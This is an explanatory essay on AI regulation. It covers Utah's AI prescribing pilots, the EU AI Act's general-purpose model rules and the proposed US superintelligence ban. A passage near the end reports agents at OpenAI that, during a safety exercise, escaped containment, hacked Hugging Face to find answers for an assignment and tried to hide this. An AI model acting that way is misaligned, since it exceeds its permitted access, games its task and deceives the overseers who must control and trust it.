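Utah offers a case of permitted use that starts small. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from a company called Nolla Health assesses patients' acne and issues prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of supervision:

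1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a sample each week.

Nolla's legal permission is equally narrow. The company's agreement with Utah, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), gives it relief from state rules only for the services in its approved proposal, and only for twelve months. Nolla would therefore have no right to let its AI prescribe antidepressants, even if the AI were capable of it. Any change to the proposal needs a written amendment signed by every party. The company also may not use its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm that the AI's output causes.

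The three stages provide useful evidence, but less than they might seem to. If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without one, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. This may be acceptable for skin creams, partly because the short list limits how much harm a wrong choice can do.

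A list of drugs the AI may prescribe doesn't limit what it has to recognise. Spots that look like acne can be a side effect of steroids, and the right response may then be to prescribe nothing from the list. The Utah Medical Board (2026) raised a similar objection to the state's earlier pilot with Doctronic. In that pilot, the AI renews patients' existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* presents as routine work. The board replied that every refill requires somebody to reassess the patient, adjust doses safely, and watch for side effects and new drug interactions.

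This is a small version of Yudkowsky's argument that hard jobs contain subproblems from many fields. The board's letter shows that a job with a short description can require wide medical knowledge. The practical danger is that a company gives an AI a job that seems narrow, and the AI lacks the knowledge to do it.

### How the EU AI Act added a category for breadth

Law usually regulates what people do with a tool. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, accordingly sorted AI systems mainly by "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 keeps this method for most systems. It bans a few uses and classes a longer list as high-risk, including software that filters job applications or helps decide who gets a loan. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks,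 keep records and arrange human oversight.

If the pharmacy chain uses a model to tell customers its opening hours, it has few legal requirements to meet beyond making clear that they are talking to a machine. Using the same model to rank applicants for a job at the counter makes that system high-risk, even though the model's competence hasn't changed.

The draft had an obvious gap because a model that can translate, write software and summarise medical notes has no single intended purpose, and its developer may not know what customers will build with it. In 2022 the EU's member governments proposed to extend some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk work. A developer could have avoided these rules by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith. In the terms of the argument against confinement, the governments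 would accept a written limit on use unless the developer had reason to expect people to ignore it.

ChatGPT appeared that November, and the negotiations that followed produced a separate category for general-purpose AI models. The final Act defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" however the developer sells them, and can be built into a variety of products by other companies. The preamble explains that those companies need to understand a model's abilities to meet their own obligations. For example, a pharmacy can't judge whether its assistant is safe if only the supplier knows how the model behaves.

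This definition concerns present competence, and it requires far less than the ability to do "any task". The Act sets no number of tasks for a wide range. Its preamble suggests that a model should count if it has at least a billion weights and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts). In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission added a rough test, which a model passes if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. A model that passes can still fall outside the category if it does only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples include a model trained only to transcribe speech.

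Developers of general-purpose models have had four main duties since August 2025:

- keep technical documents on the model's training and testing, including the tasks it is meant to perform and the developer's rules on acceptable use
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

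Developers who release their weights openly can be exempt from the first two duties. Developers of the most capable models have heavier duties, because the Act treats these models as a possible "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

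The Act thus regulates both breadth and use, under separate rules. If the pharmacy turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants, it takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to plan for foreseeable misuse, so it doesn't assume that people will keep to a system's intended purpose. These duties will seem far too weak to a reader who believes that nobody can confine a general model. A reader who trusts contracts and software limits may wonder why a model needs rules of its own before anybody has used it for something risky. The best reason for such rules is that one flaw in a popular model can reach thousands of products, and only the model's developer can inspect the cause.

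### What the proposed American ban would cover

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to forbid some AI systems outright. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes two definitions of superintelligence and the size limit for the pause, and Reason quotes a further ban on "precursor" traits. Together they give four tests:

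| Test | What the bill would do | Does the test depend on breadth? |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks | Ban it permanently | Yes |
| Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Ban it permanently | Not directly |
| Shows any one of six precursor traits | Ban it | No |
| Used 10^25 or more operations in training | Pause work until the department has staff and rules | No |

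Small changes in such wording have large effects. Three weeks earlier, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Chen and colleagues believe that current models already match people across a broad range, so on their view the earlier wording would have banned products now on sale. Exceeding people in most domains is a stricter test. The phrase about easy modification also covered what a system could soon become. A 2025 Senate provision on congress.wiki goes further, defining AGI by its "potential to match or exceed human intelligence" across most cognitive tasks. A loose definition does little harm there because the provision concerns a committee that would study the subject, whereas the Sanders bill carries prison sentences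 of up to 20 years.

Whether the bill covers narrow systems depends on which test applies. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The first test clearly leaves out AlphaFold and hurricane models. The pause would also leave out most narrow systems, but only because training them takes less computation than the limit. The protein model ESM3 took about 10^24 operations to train, roughly a tenth of the limit, so a successor trained with ten times as many would reach it even if it still modeled only proteins.

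The precursor traits could apply to narrow systems of any size. Roll Call's examples include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. A system that can only design pathogens is still a legitimate worry, so a law that exempted all narrow systems would miss one of the worst cases. But a poker program that bluffs also deceives humans in the everyday sense, and regulators or courts would have to decide whether the law covers it.

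Reason mainly objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The bill would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of the listed traits, the first of which is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. When they announced the bill, the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. Reason adds that the bill would punish people for what a system could do instead of for harm it has done, and that the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent.

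The criticism of the wording is sound. A defender could argue that automating a process means automating all of it, and OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they receive. But that defense doesn't cover "greatly accelerate", which some current models may already satisfy. A company that risks prison for recklessness would be unlikely to rely on the more lenient interpretation.

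Supporters of the bill think a law should not wait for harm. Sanders told the Associated Press that a system smarter than people could act independently of human control. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because he thought superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. If they are right about the danger, a rule based on conduct would take effect too late, because the first serious violation might itself cause the catastrophe.

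Sanders' announcement also referred to an incident at OpenAI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that, during a safety exercise, more than a thousand of the company's agents escaped containment, hacked another firm, Hugging Face, to find answers for an assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. This is serious evidence that capable agents can break out of technical limits, though these agents did so to finish their assignment. The incident supports strict containment rules at least as well as it supports a ban on general ability.

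Not everyone who shares the sponsors' fears wants this bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a more measured approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international halt to dangerous advances that would preserve access to current, safe AI applications. That would avoid outlawing today's products, but regulators would still have to decide which advances are dangerous and which applications are safe.

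Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. He said on a podcast in November that it should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican votes. Because the bill would target one ability, its drafters would have to define recursive self-improvement but not general intelligence. According to Reason, the current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.
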